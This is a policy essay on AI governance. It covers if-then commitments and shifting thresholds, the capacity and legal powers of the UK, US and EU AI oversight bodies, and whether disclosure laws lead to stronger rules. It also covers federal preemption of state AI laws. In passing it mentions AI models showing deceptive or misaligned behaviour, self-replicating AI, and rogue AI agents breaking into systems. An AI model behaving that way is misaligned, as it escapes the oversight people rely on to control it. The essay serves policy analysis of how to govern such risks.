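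Thresholds can also move as models approach them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that someone writing triggers in 2020 would have called for a pause once AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and that models have now done this or come close. Anthropic has provided milder examples. In 2024 it downgraded one threshold, for AI that can copy itself and survive independently, to a "checkpoint", which called for more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards but no longer automatically required those safeguards. In 2026 it removed a threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, leaving only a much higher one. The early thresholds may have been too low, at least in the first case, where Anthropic concluded that the ability did not justify stronger safeguards. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company changed a threshold for that reason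 or because its models were about to reach it.

Karnofsky would make the consequences milder so that companies can be honest about the risks. This is reasonable while companies test themselves, but it gives up much of the protection the trigger was meant to provide. A law could keep the stronger consequence if someone other than the company ran the tests and declared the result. Where that is not yet possible, a company's own finding could at least trigger light duties, such as immediate notice to the government and access for outside testers, who would then decide whether the model had crossed the higher threshold.

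## What must a government be able to do when the time to act comes?

Once a trigger is met, officials have to carry out the response. Suppose a company tells a government that its new model can break into well-protected computers. The government needs staff who understand the report, a way to test the model itself, somewhere secure to keep what it learns, the legal power to order a change, and some practice in doing all this quickly. If any of these is missing, the government may know about the danger and still be unable to reduce it, as in the earlier worked example, where the government paid for disclosure and suffered the full harm anyway.

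### What capacity consists of

**Technical staff** matter most, according to Winter and Bullock, and governments struggle to hire them. AI companies can pay orders of magnitude more, US hiring procedures are outdated, and the EU is under political pressure to balance its posts among member states' nationalities. Winter and Bullock want governments to employ more experts than their current work requires, to have enough in an emergency. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts the US government could call in. A reserve would cost less than permanent staff, but many of its members would probably work for the companies the government was worried about.

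**Testing** lets officials check a company's results. It is getting harder because companies increasingly release AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test of only the final booking could pass an agent that had made a huge mistake along the way. In November 2026 there was still no standard way to test how safely agents behave in the real world.

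To **handle secrets securely**, a government needs protected computers, staff with security clearances, and rules about who else may see a company's reports. National security agencies have decades of experience with this, but a new AI office does not automatically have it.

**Legal power** means that an office can make a company do something it would rather not do, such as delay a release or hand over a model for testing, instead of relying on the company to agree.

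**Practice** matters because some emergencies leave no time to work out who is in charge. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Winter and Bullock argue that agencies cannot coordinate in an emergency at short notice unless they already have a working system for sharing sensitive information.

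| Part of capacity | How long it takes to build |
|---|---|
| Technical staff | The UK's institute opened in November 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff by June 2026 |
| Testing | A US order of June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability |
| Secure handling | Often months to clear one employee, and longer to set up a whole office |
| Legal power | The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to withdraw a general-purpose model in August 2026 |
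| Practice | Perhaps weeks for a first exercise, which agencies would then have to repeat |

A government can work on most of these at once, but starting from nothing, it would probably still need at least two years. That is far longer than the seven-week break-even point in the earlier example.

Governments can also lose capacity quickly. In 2026 Britain began moving responsibility for science and technology into a new, larger department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a change takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. He wanted assurances that the AI Security Institute would keep up its momentum in the meantime.

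### Three government bodies compared

The UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European AI Office examine frontier models for their governments. The Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026.

| | UK institute | US centre | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
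| Budget | £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | $10m a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Very small, with no permanent head | Divided between enforcing the rules and promoting AI |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | Can demand access to models the Act covers |
| Power to order a change | None | None | Through the Commission |

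Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight or nine times as much funding as its American counterpart, slightly less than the "roughly ten times" Winter and Bullock reported in April 2026. The institute gives its funding as £66 million a year. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million, and nearly nine times the American budget. The Associated Press puts the ratio at about eight.

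The gap may since have widened. Britain's October 2026 Budget gave the institute an extra £120 million, though Professional Security's *Budget comments* does not specify over how many years. If the money is spread over three years, the institute will have about 14 times the American centre's present budget. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

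Congress could reverse the gap. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that a bill he co-wrote would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That would exceed the British institute's regular funding, but after authorising the funding, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

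The comparison also leaves out some of each country's capacity. The British institute has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion. In the US, the National Security Agency (NSA), which has far greater resources than the centre, also assesses models' hacking ability.

The UK's science and technology department, DSIT, reports that the British institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. But the institute is a research organisation and cannot penalise a company that refuses access or ignores its findings.

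The American centre has unstable leadership as well as low funding. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, but critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. If that happened, the centre's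 warnings would no longer be reliable.

### What can the EU order?

The European AI Office has the legal powers that the other two bodies lack. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act set out what it and the rest of the Commission can do about general-purpose models:

1. **Demand information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a company to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. The AI Office may first discuss the matter with the company in what the Act calls a "structured dialogue".
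2. **Test the model (Article 92).** The AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has received is not enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must consult a board of national representatives first. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
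3. **Require changes (Article 93).** The Commission can require a company to comply with the Act or, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, to reduce a systemic risk. It can also have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

The Act calls all of these "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses one or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

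The Commission sent its first information requests in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. This first step gives officials some practice, but it does not show that the AI Office could test a frontier model well or that the Commission would order a company to withdraw one.

The steps protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they take time. Article 93 does not expressly require the Commission to evaluate a model before restricting it, so the Commission might be able to move faster in an emergency. A company could then argue in court that the order lacked evidence, and the AI Office would need its own experts to answer. An order to withdraw a model applies only to the EU market, so a company in California could keep training the model and selling it elsewhere.

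### The American approach is voluntary

The US government gets access to new models by agreement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, told several agencies to set up a voluntary system within 60 days of 2 June 2026. The agencies would develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

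A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The developer and the government would also jointly choose trusted partners to use the model early and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

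The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or government approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as an attempt to expand national security oversight without those measures. TechTarget questions how voluntary the system will be for companies that want government contracts, since refusing access might count against them.

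To build government capacity, the order calls for more cybersecurity hiring and for a clearinghouse, run with industry, to check software flaws and coordinate repairs. A researcher at IAPS, an AI policy research group, thought the order had begun to lay the institutional foundations that more capable AI will require.

However, the order covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help design a pathogen. The order also creates no power to delay a release, so if the NSA found a serious danger on day 29, the company could still release the model on day 31.

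A bill introduced in November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after substantial changes, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would check whether the model could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.

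If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would stop a slow agency from blocking a product indefinitely, a real danger with licensing. But if the agency had too few testers, a dangerous model could be released because its review wasn't finished in time. A compulsory review with a deadline therefore needs a budget that grows with the number of models.

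Even a review that finished on time could take 60 days. It would keep the model off the market but give other developers, including foreign ones, two months to catch up.

The White House accord of September 2026 builds capacity inside companies instead. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is supposed to do four things:

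- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into computer systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- hire an external auditor or evaluator to check them too
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

There is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In December the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would only "aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

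These dates make the accord more concrete than most voluntary promises. The companies may catch problems that a government office would miss, because their staff work with the models every day. But by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The accord also gives officials no new power, so even if every company complied, the government would be no better able to act against one that later stopped.

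### Building a brake without deciding to use it

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July 2026, proposes building the ability to slow AI development without deciding now whether to use it. The proposal takes the reasoning behind policy optionality further than most others, because it prepares for a step that would affect the whole industry.

Supporters and opponents of a slowdown could both accept such a plan. Supporters need the means to carry out a slowdown, while opponents might prefer an orderly one to one improvised after a disaster. But they may disagree about what counts as ready. For instance, a government could say it is prepared because it has the legal power to stop a large training run, even though it has no way to tell whether the run has stopped.

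To make a slowdown work, officials would have to know who was training the largest models and verify that those companies had complied. They would also need rules for deciding when training could resume, so that a temporary measure did not continue by default. A single country could set all this up alone, but if it then slowed its own companies, foreign rivals could overtake them. An effective slowdown would therefore probably also require agreements with other governments, which could take longer to arrange than anything in the table above.

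A narrower option is to stop a dangerous product from reaching users. After the November 2026 midterm elections, a business group called the Leadership Now Project urged Congress to let the government halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A halt on deployment would be much easier to enforce, since release is public, but it would do nothing about a model that was dangerous while its developer was still using it internally.

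### Could the capacity do harm?

Libertarians worry, with some reason, that a government equipped to intervene will do so when it isn't necessary. Trained staff may want to justify their jobs, and a politician under pressure after an incident may choose a drastic measure because it is available. A less scrupulous government could also use these powers to protect itself or punish its opponents.

This objection became harder to dismiss after a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that current models were too unreliable to control weapons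 on their own.

The department held that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint are supposed to make those decisions, and a commander would not want to discover during an operation that a supplier forbade the next step. That is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for penalising Anthropic in its other business. The department could reply that Anthropic's restrictions might also affect systems built by other contractors.

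Winter and Bullock side with Anthropic. They think the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for taking a legal position in a contract negotiation. The measures it took or threatened included shutting the company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to modify a model. Yet they admit that a government might need these same measures immediately in a real emergency, for example if a company had released a model with a catastrophic flaw and refused to fix it.

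For this reason they do not recommend expanding emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act. They favour measures that help a government protect people without making it much better at threatening them, including model testing, expert hiring and stronger security at AI companies. They also propose that officials be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. That would require reliable tests of whether a system refuses and someone willing to enforce the rule against the government.

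Their distinction between safer and more dangerous powers is useful, but even a testing office carries some risk. An administration could ignore unwelcome results or keep them secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security encourages secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. The NSA's test is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treats all companies alike.

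Winter and Bullock would also rely on oversight by Congress and the White House, but the White House cannot be trusted to restrain an abuse that it ordered. Congress is a better check when its majority is willing to oppose the president. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and, according to Lau and colleagues, plan to investigate AI companies and the administration's links with the industry. A cross-party House caucus has also formed to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. This oversight could weaken again after the next election.

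Legislatures can also struggle to get answers from a public body even when it isn't hiding anything in particular. In Britain, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had asked to meet the AI Security Institute in July and waited almost two months for a response. The date the institute then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. A law that gives a testing office more money could also require the office to appear before the legislature and publish its results, with dangerous details removed.

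A government without capacity may also overreact, so the objection that capacity leads to premature action is less convincing. Winter and Bullock argue that a well-informed government can respond to an emergency less heavy-handedly. *The AI Adoption Gap*, from the research organisation Forethought, raises a similar concern about officials' own use of AI: after a crisis, the US government might rush to adopt advanced systems it had previously neglected. Neither argument proves that trained officials will show restraint, but being able to test a model gives them the option of restricting only its dangerous function. Without that ability, they may have to choose between banning the whole model and doing nothing.

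The power to delay one model's release for a fixed period is probably safer to grant in advance than the power to make a company change its model or to take the model over, because a delay does not give the government a new tool for surveillance or war. A delay could still ruin a company that had offended the president, so the law would need to state what evidence justifies one and let a court review it quickly. The law could also make the order expire after, say, 30 days unless an independent panel agreed to extend it.

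## Do transparency rules lead to stronger rules, or take their place?

No American agency has the power to delay a dangerous model, and only a legislature can create that power. If a disclosure law is already in force when legislators consider creating it, they may be more willing to go further, or they may feel that they have already dealt with AI.

People who favour disclosure as a first step expect officials to gain expertise by reading companies' reports. They also expect the reports to expose problems, and the auditors, researchers and campaigners who use them to become supporters of further rules. Critics expect disclosure to reduce public pressure for stronger rules. Companies write their own safety frameworks, so officials may start to treat the companies' idea of a safe model as the standard. Lobbyists can also oppose any new bill by pointing out that the state already regulates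 AI.

A government that never moves from transparency rules to stronger ones has not necessarily failed, because honest disclosures might show that the risk is small. Transparency rules do harm only if they make legislators less likely to act when there is strong evidence of serious risk.

### First steps in climate policy

The most developed argument that early rules can lead to stronger ones comes from climate policy. Economists usually recommend a carbon price that rises over time, but governments have struggled to pass one. In *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018) advise governments to identify what is blocking the stricter policy, then choose a first policy that removes the obstacle. The obstacle might be cost, opposition from groups that would lose money, weak institutions, or a fear that other countries will benefit without doing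 their share.

Their examples are Germany and California. Germany's subsidies for renewable power made the technology cheaper and created an industry with an interest in further climate policy. California had regulated air pollution for decades, so it already had an agency capable of running a carbon market. PIK (2018), a German climate research institute, described a possible next step for coal: Germany would close a few gigawatts of coal power by regulation and link the closures to a higher carbon price in the following decade so that the fall in emissions would last.

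Two successful cases can illustrate a theory but cannot test it. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing. This is better evidence, but the order of the policies does not show that the early ones caused the later ones. A country whose voters were growing more worried about the climate would probably pass easy laws first and hard ones later anyway.

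Disclosure rules also create fewer beneficiaries than subsidies do. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* recommends starting with support for investment in new technologies, because such support produces political change as well as innovation. A solar company that exists because of a subsidy has money and employees to defend the policy. The nearest equivalents in AI are companies that audit and test models, and there are few of them so far.

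### The Toxics Release Inventory

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a closer precedent for AI disclosure. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories had to report how much of several hundred chemicals they released each year, and the EPA published the figures. The law set no limit on releases, but reported releases of the chemicals covered from the beginning fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

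Some of that fall was probably a response to publicity. The economist James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. But some of the reported fall was not a real drop in pollution. Factories that used less than a set amount of a chemical did not have to report it, and in 2008 Lori Bennear estimated that factories dropping below that cutoff might account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Other pollution rules also tightened during the 1990s.

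A stronger law followed the first inventory figures, which were published in 1989 and showed that factories were releasing more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. Supporters of stricter rules used the figures in Congress. Over the previous two decades, the EPA had set limits for only seven toxic air pollutants. In 1990 Congress listed 189 and ordered the EPA to set standards for the industries that emitted them.

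However, disclosure through the inventory probably did more to shape the 1990 law's section on toxic chemicals than to get the law passed. Congress had other reasons to act. The law also dealt with acid rain, which legislators had fought over for most of the 1980s. A new president had promised to strengthen the Clean Air Act, and a supporter of stricter rules had replaced a senator from a coal state as Senate majority leader.

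In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure changes companies' conduct only if people get the information when they are making a decision, understand it, and care enough to choose differently. Companies must then notice those choices and find it worthwhile to improve. A hygiene grade in a restaurant's window meets these conditions well, since a diner reads it at the door and can eat somewhere else.

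Disclosure is poorly suited to catastrophic AI risk. A customer who switches to a more careful company's chatbot is no safer from an engineered pandemic, because the careless company's model is still available to everyone else. Insurers, investors and regulators have better reasons to respond to disclosures, but they need results they can compare, and each AI company currently chooses its own tests.

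### Experiments on crowding out

The best evidence for the critics' view comes from survey experiments. In 2019 three behavioural scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments on whether a painless policy reduces support for a costly one. The costly policy was a carbon tax of $40 per ton, and the painless one was a *nudge* that would automatically enrol households in a green electricity plan but let them opt out.

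In the first three experiments, some people could choose only whether to adopt the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later experiments, the researchers mainly changed which policy people considered first.

| Group | Support for the tax alone, or considered first | Support with a nudge available, or considered first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
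| About 400 people online | 72% | 63% (not statistically significant) |
| About 400, told more about the tax's costs | 46% | 38% (not statistically significant) |
| About 400, told more about the tax's costs | 45% | 26% |
| About 400, offered a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
| About 400 people online | 61% | 43% |
| Alumni of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The pension result shows that the nudge reduced support for the tax only when both dealt with the same problem, so the drop was not simply due to reluctance to adopt two policies at once. The alumni result also matters because 54% of all the alumni surveyed had held jobs that influenced public policy. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

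The researchers also found two messages that restored support for the tax. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. When people considered the nudge first but learned how little it would reduce emissions, support for the tax was 72%. Telling them that the government could use revenue from the tax to cut other taxes had a similar effect. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

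In the earlier worked example, a government with a 90% chance of succeeding at each step (detecting, deciding and acting) had an expected cost of 6.4. If its disclosure law lowered the chance of deciding to respond by the same proportion as the alumni's support fell, that chance would drop from 90% to about 70%. The expected cost would rise to 9.5, just below the 10 for restricting AI immediately. The law would still be worth having if the government would otherwise have only a 50% chance of detecting the risk, because the expected cost without the law would be 12.1. The true effect could be far smaller, since answering a survey is much less consequential than voting in a legislature.

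In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voluntary promises by companies. They asked voters, environmental activists and government officials about strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary programme and asked again. In different versions of the programme, companies would use either 30% or 70% recycled plastic, and either half or all of the industry would take part.

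Modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, and the number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. In simulations based on these results, Malhotra (2019) found that supporters of regulation had the advantage in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry made a weak promise, and 4% when it made a strong one.

AI companies' safety frameworks closely resemble a weak promise by a whole industry. Most of the leading companies have one, but the median framework scored only 18% in Stelling and colleagues' study. Like these frameworks, the White House accord may reassure people. State disclosure laws differ in that companies cannot withdraw from them, and voters may see a law as a first step towards stronger rules. But voters who hear that every large developer must follow a safety framework may not realise that each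 company writes its own.

Voluntary action might also delay public rules rather than prevent them. In the formal model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

None of these experiments tested a disclosure law, and each measured opinions shortly after people read about a policy. They could detect a quick drop in support for stronger rules but not a later rise, and disclosure might take years to expose a problem and win supporters.

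### When the reporting rule itself is at risk

Both accounts assume that the disclosure rule survives, but US greenhouse-gas reporting shows that a later government may try to remove it. The EPA created the reporting programme in 2009, and about 8,200 large emitters report to it each year (Chemnick 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). Limits on emissions from cars and power plants came later. Stronger rules would probably have come without the reports, because the Supreme Court had already ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases were pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and voters had elected a president who wanted to regulate them.

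Another election reversed most of this. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its vehicle standards and withdrew their legal basis, its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public (EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026)). In September it repealed the limits on power plants' greenhouse gas emissions. It also proposed a rule that could prevent future administrations from setting new ones (The Korea Times' *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants* (2026)).

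The reporting rule has lasted longer. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed ending reporting for most types of source and suspending it for the rest until 2034. By early November 2026 the agency had not finalised the proposal. EPA had received more than 50,000 comments, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). Some businesses asked the agency to keep all or part of the programme, as did a Republican and a Democratic senator, who feared that repeal would hurt investment in carbon capture and make US energy exports less competitive.

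This is some evidence that disclosure creates supporters, but the businesses were defending the data they used and may not have been asking for limits on emissions.

The programme has weakened even without a repeal. The EPA moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from March to October 2026, and then to March 2027. It said the second delay was partly because its electronic reporting system was not ready. The agency has lost nearly a quarter of its staff since January 2025. Two environmental groups have sued over the second delay. Colorado, which had relied on the federal system, made its own forms to keep its October deadline.

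### What has happened in AI law?

| Date | Event | Change | Explanations other than disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | A stronger bill fails | No state had a frontier disclosure law yet |
| September 2025 | California adopts SB 53 | Disclosure begins | The veto had ruled out a stronger bill for the time being |
| March 2026 | New York narrows its RAISE Act | Weaker | Federal threats against state laws; industry pressure |
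| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its 2024 AI act | Weaker | Lawsuits; fear of high costs |
| July 2026 | Illinois requires audits | Stronger | Audit proposals older than SB 53 |
| Autumn 2026 | Calls for wider state and federal rules | Possibly stronger | Break-ins by AI agents; the midterm elections |

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits and a way to shut a model down, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53, the disclosure law that followed, dropped all three provisions. Disclosure took the place of the stronger rules but did not cause their defeat, because SB 1047 had been vetoed a year earlier. Without SB 53, California would probably have had no frontier AI law.

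New York is the best evidence that a disclosure law can limit how strict later rules are. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After California adopted SB 53, the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban, lowered the fines and brought the text closer to California's. SB 53 gave opponents of the ban an alternative that another large state had already accepted.

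Some of New York's rules, such as its shorter deadline for reporting incidents, still went further than California's. The governor also had other reasons to compromise. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Copying a law that industry had largely accepted was a way to reduce the risk of such a challenge.

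**Colorado** tried to begin with broad duties. Its 2024 act aimed to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI, meaning systems used in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. It did not concern frontier models. Its main duties covered notices, disclosure, risk mitigation and a right to opt out (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), and they fell on both developers and the organisations using the systems.

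The act never took effect. The governor signed it with "reservations", and attempts to amend it failed in 2025 (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Many people in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado (Taft, *Colorado Act Legislation*, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged the act in court, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

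Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) describes a move away from impact assessments and broad duties to manage risk. Consumers instead get notices, explanations of adverse decisions, a right to correct their data, and meaningful human review. The rights to correction and review make the new law more than a disclosure rule. It is also broader than the earlier law in one respect, since it has no exemption for small businesses that use these systems (Alston & Bird, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, objected that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

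In Colorado, a notice-based law did replace a stronger one, as the critics would predict. But the stronger law was already in trouble, so the availability of a notice-based law was at most one reason for its defeat. Colorado's experience also fits Pahle and colleagues' warning about adopting strict policies before the obstacles to them are gone. Because the 2024 act was repealed before it took effect, nobody learned whether its impact assessments would have reduced discrimination or how much they would have cost.

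Illinois built on California's SB 53 by copying its definitions and adding an independent audit, but disclosure under SB 53 can hardly have caused the addition. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025, three months before California adopted SB 53, that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering annual outside audits. When Illinois acted, SB 53 had been in force for only about six months, and California had not yet published any summary of the incident reports it received. SB 53 may have made the Illinois law easier to write and pass by providing a model to copy, but that is little evidence that the disclosed information was valuable.

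The events of autumn 2026 are harder to interpret. OpenAI asked California to broaden SB 53, and members of Congress proposed mandatory government reviews of new models. A federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan covers third-party audits as well as risk transparency and incident reporting. Democrats also won the House in November, which would have improved the chances of stricter AI rules regardless of what SB 53 had revealed.

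The attack on Hugging Face is the most obvious cause of the new interest, and the attack did not become public through SB 53. But the law already defined a reportable incident, so its author and OpenAI could quickly point to the gap and suggest how to fill it. Without the law, they would have had to start by arguing that developers should report incidents at all.

No state has yet clearly passed a stronger rule because of what a disclosure law revealed. SB 53 is still new, and a few states that copy one another provide little evidence either way. New York's retreat suggests that a weaker law in one state can lead another to weaken its own, while Illinois shows that this does not always happen.

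### How to make a second step more likely

Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018) describes sequencing as choosing today's policy based on the barriers to stricter policy later. One barrier to licensing AI models is that no test can show that a model is safe. A disclosure law that collects whatever results companies already have will do little to lower this barrier. A law that requires some common tests, and pays for government staff to repeat them, would give a future licensing agency tests and results it could use. Common tests would also help insurers and investors compare companies.

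Legislators can reduce crowding out by stating a disclosure law's limits in its text. They could write that the law does not prevent the release of any model, and list the risks it does not address. Such a statement would be easy to add, but sponsors like to present a new law as a solution, and fewer voters will read a sentence in a statute than hear a governor's speech. Malhotra suggests that outside bodies monitor companies' voluntary efforts and tell the public what they find. For AI, an auditor could publish how demanding each safety framework is, which the Illinois audit does not cover.

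A law can also schedule the second decision. California's yearly review covers only the definitions of who must comply. The legislature could extend the review to whether disclosure is still enough, and require a vote by a set date on a specific further measure, such as outside testing before release. The vote could also end in repeal, which would be reasonable if several years of reports had revealed little danger.

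Audit requirements might create a profession with an interest in keeping them, much as subsidies created a solar industry. But if companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors may lobby for more audits without wanting stricter standards. Publicly funding independent testers would create supporters with less reason to please the companies.

Companies may accept disclosure rules in return for a promise that nothing stronger will follow, or for protection from lawsuits. This bargain can be worthwhile if the disclosure law would otherwise fail, but it gives up some of the options that disclosure was supposed to preserve. An expiry date on the promise would limit the loss.

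Finally, the reporting system should be hard to end through neglect. Legislators can write the deadlines into the statute, let outsiders sue an agency that ignores them, and have companies send the same report to more than one government. A shared form would keep the extra cost low, but more government offices would have to protect the companies' secrets.

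## What happens to later choices when federal law overrides state law?

California, New York and Illinois can strengthen their AI laws, and other states can copy them, only while Congress allows it. Under *preemption*, federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. People usually debate preemption as a question of who should regulate, but it also reduces policy optionality by leaving fewer governments able to respond once a risk becomes clear.

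A broad override would be hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023. If Congress blocked state rules before writing its own, it probably wouldn't lift the block or pass its own rules soon.

### Four kinds of override

| Design | What states may still do | Who can tighten the rules later | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Enforce general laws, but not laws aimed at AI | Congress | The ten-year proposal of 2025 |
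| Ceiling | Regulate only outside the subjects federal law covers | Congress, or a federal agency within its powers | The FRONTIER Act as introduced |
| Time-limited freeze | Nothing on the frozen subject until the freeze ends | Congress or an agency at first, then the states as well | The three-year draft of June 2026 |
| Floor | Go further than federal law, but not fall short of it | States, Congress or an agency | The proposal of November 2026 |

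Unlike a ceiling, a moratorium blocks state laws without putting a federal rule in their place. A floor removes the fewest options, but it still prevents states from choosing lighter rules than the federal ones.

### From a moratorium to a federal bill

In June 2025 a federal budget bill contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

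The Trump administration then tried to restrain the states without Congress. A president cannot cancel a state law, but Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which led to the task force that challenges state AI laws in court, also put states' funding at risk. States with AI laws that the administration considered onerous could lose part of their share of a $42.5 billion broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue.

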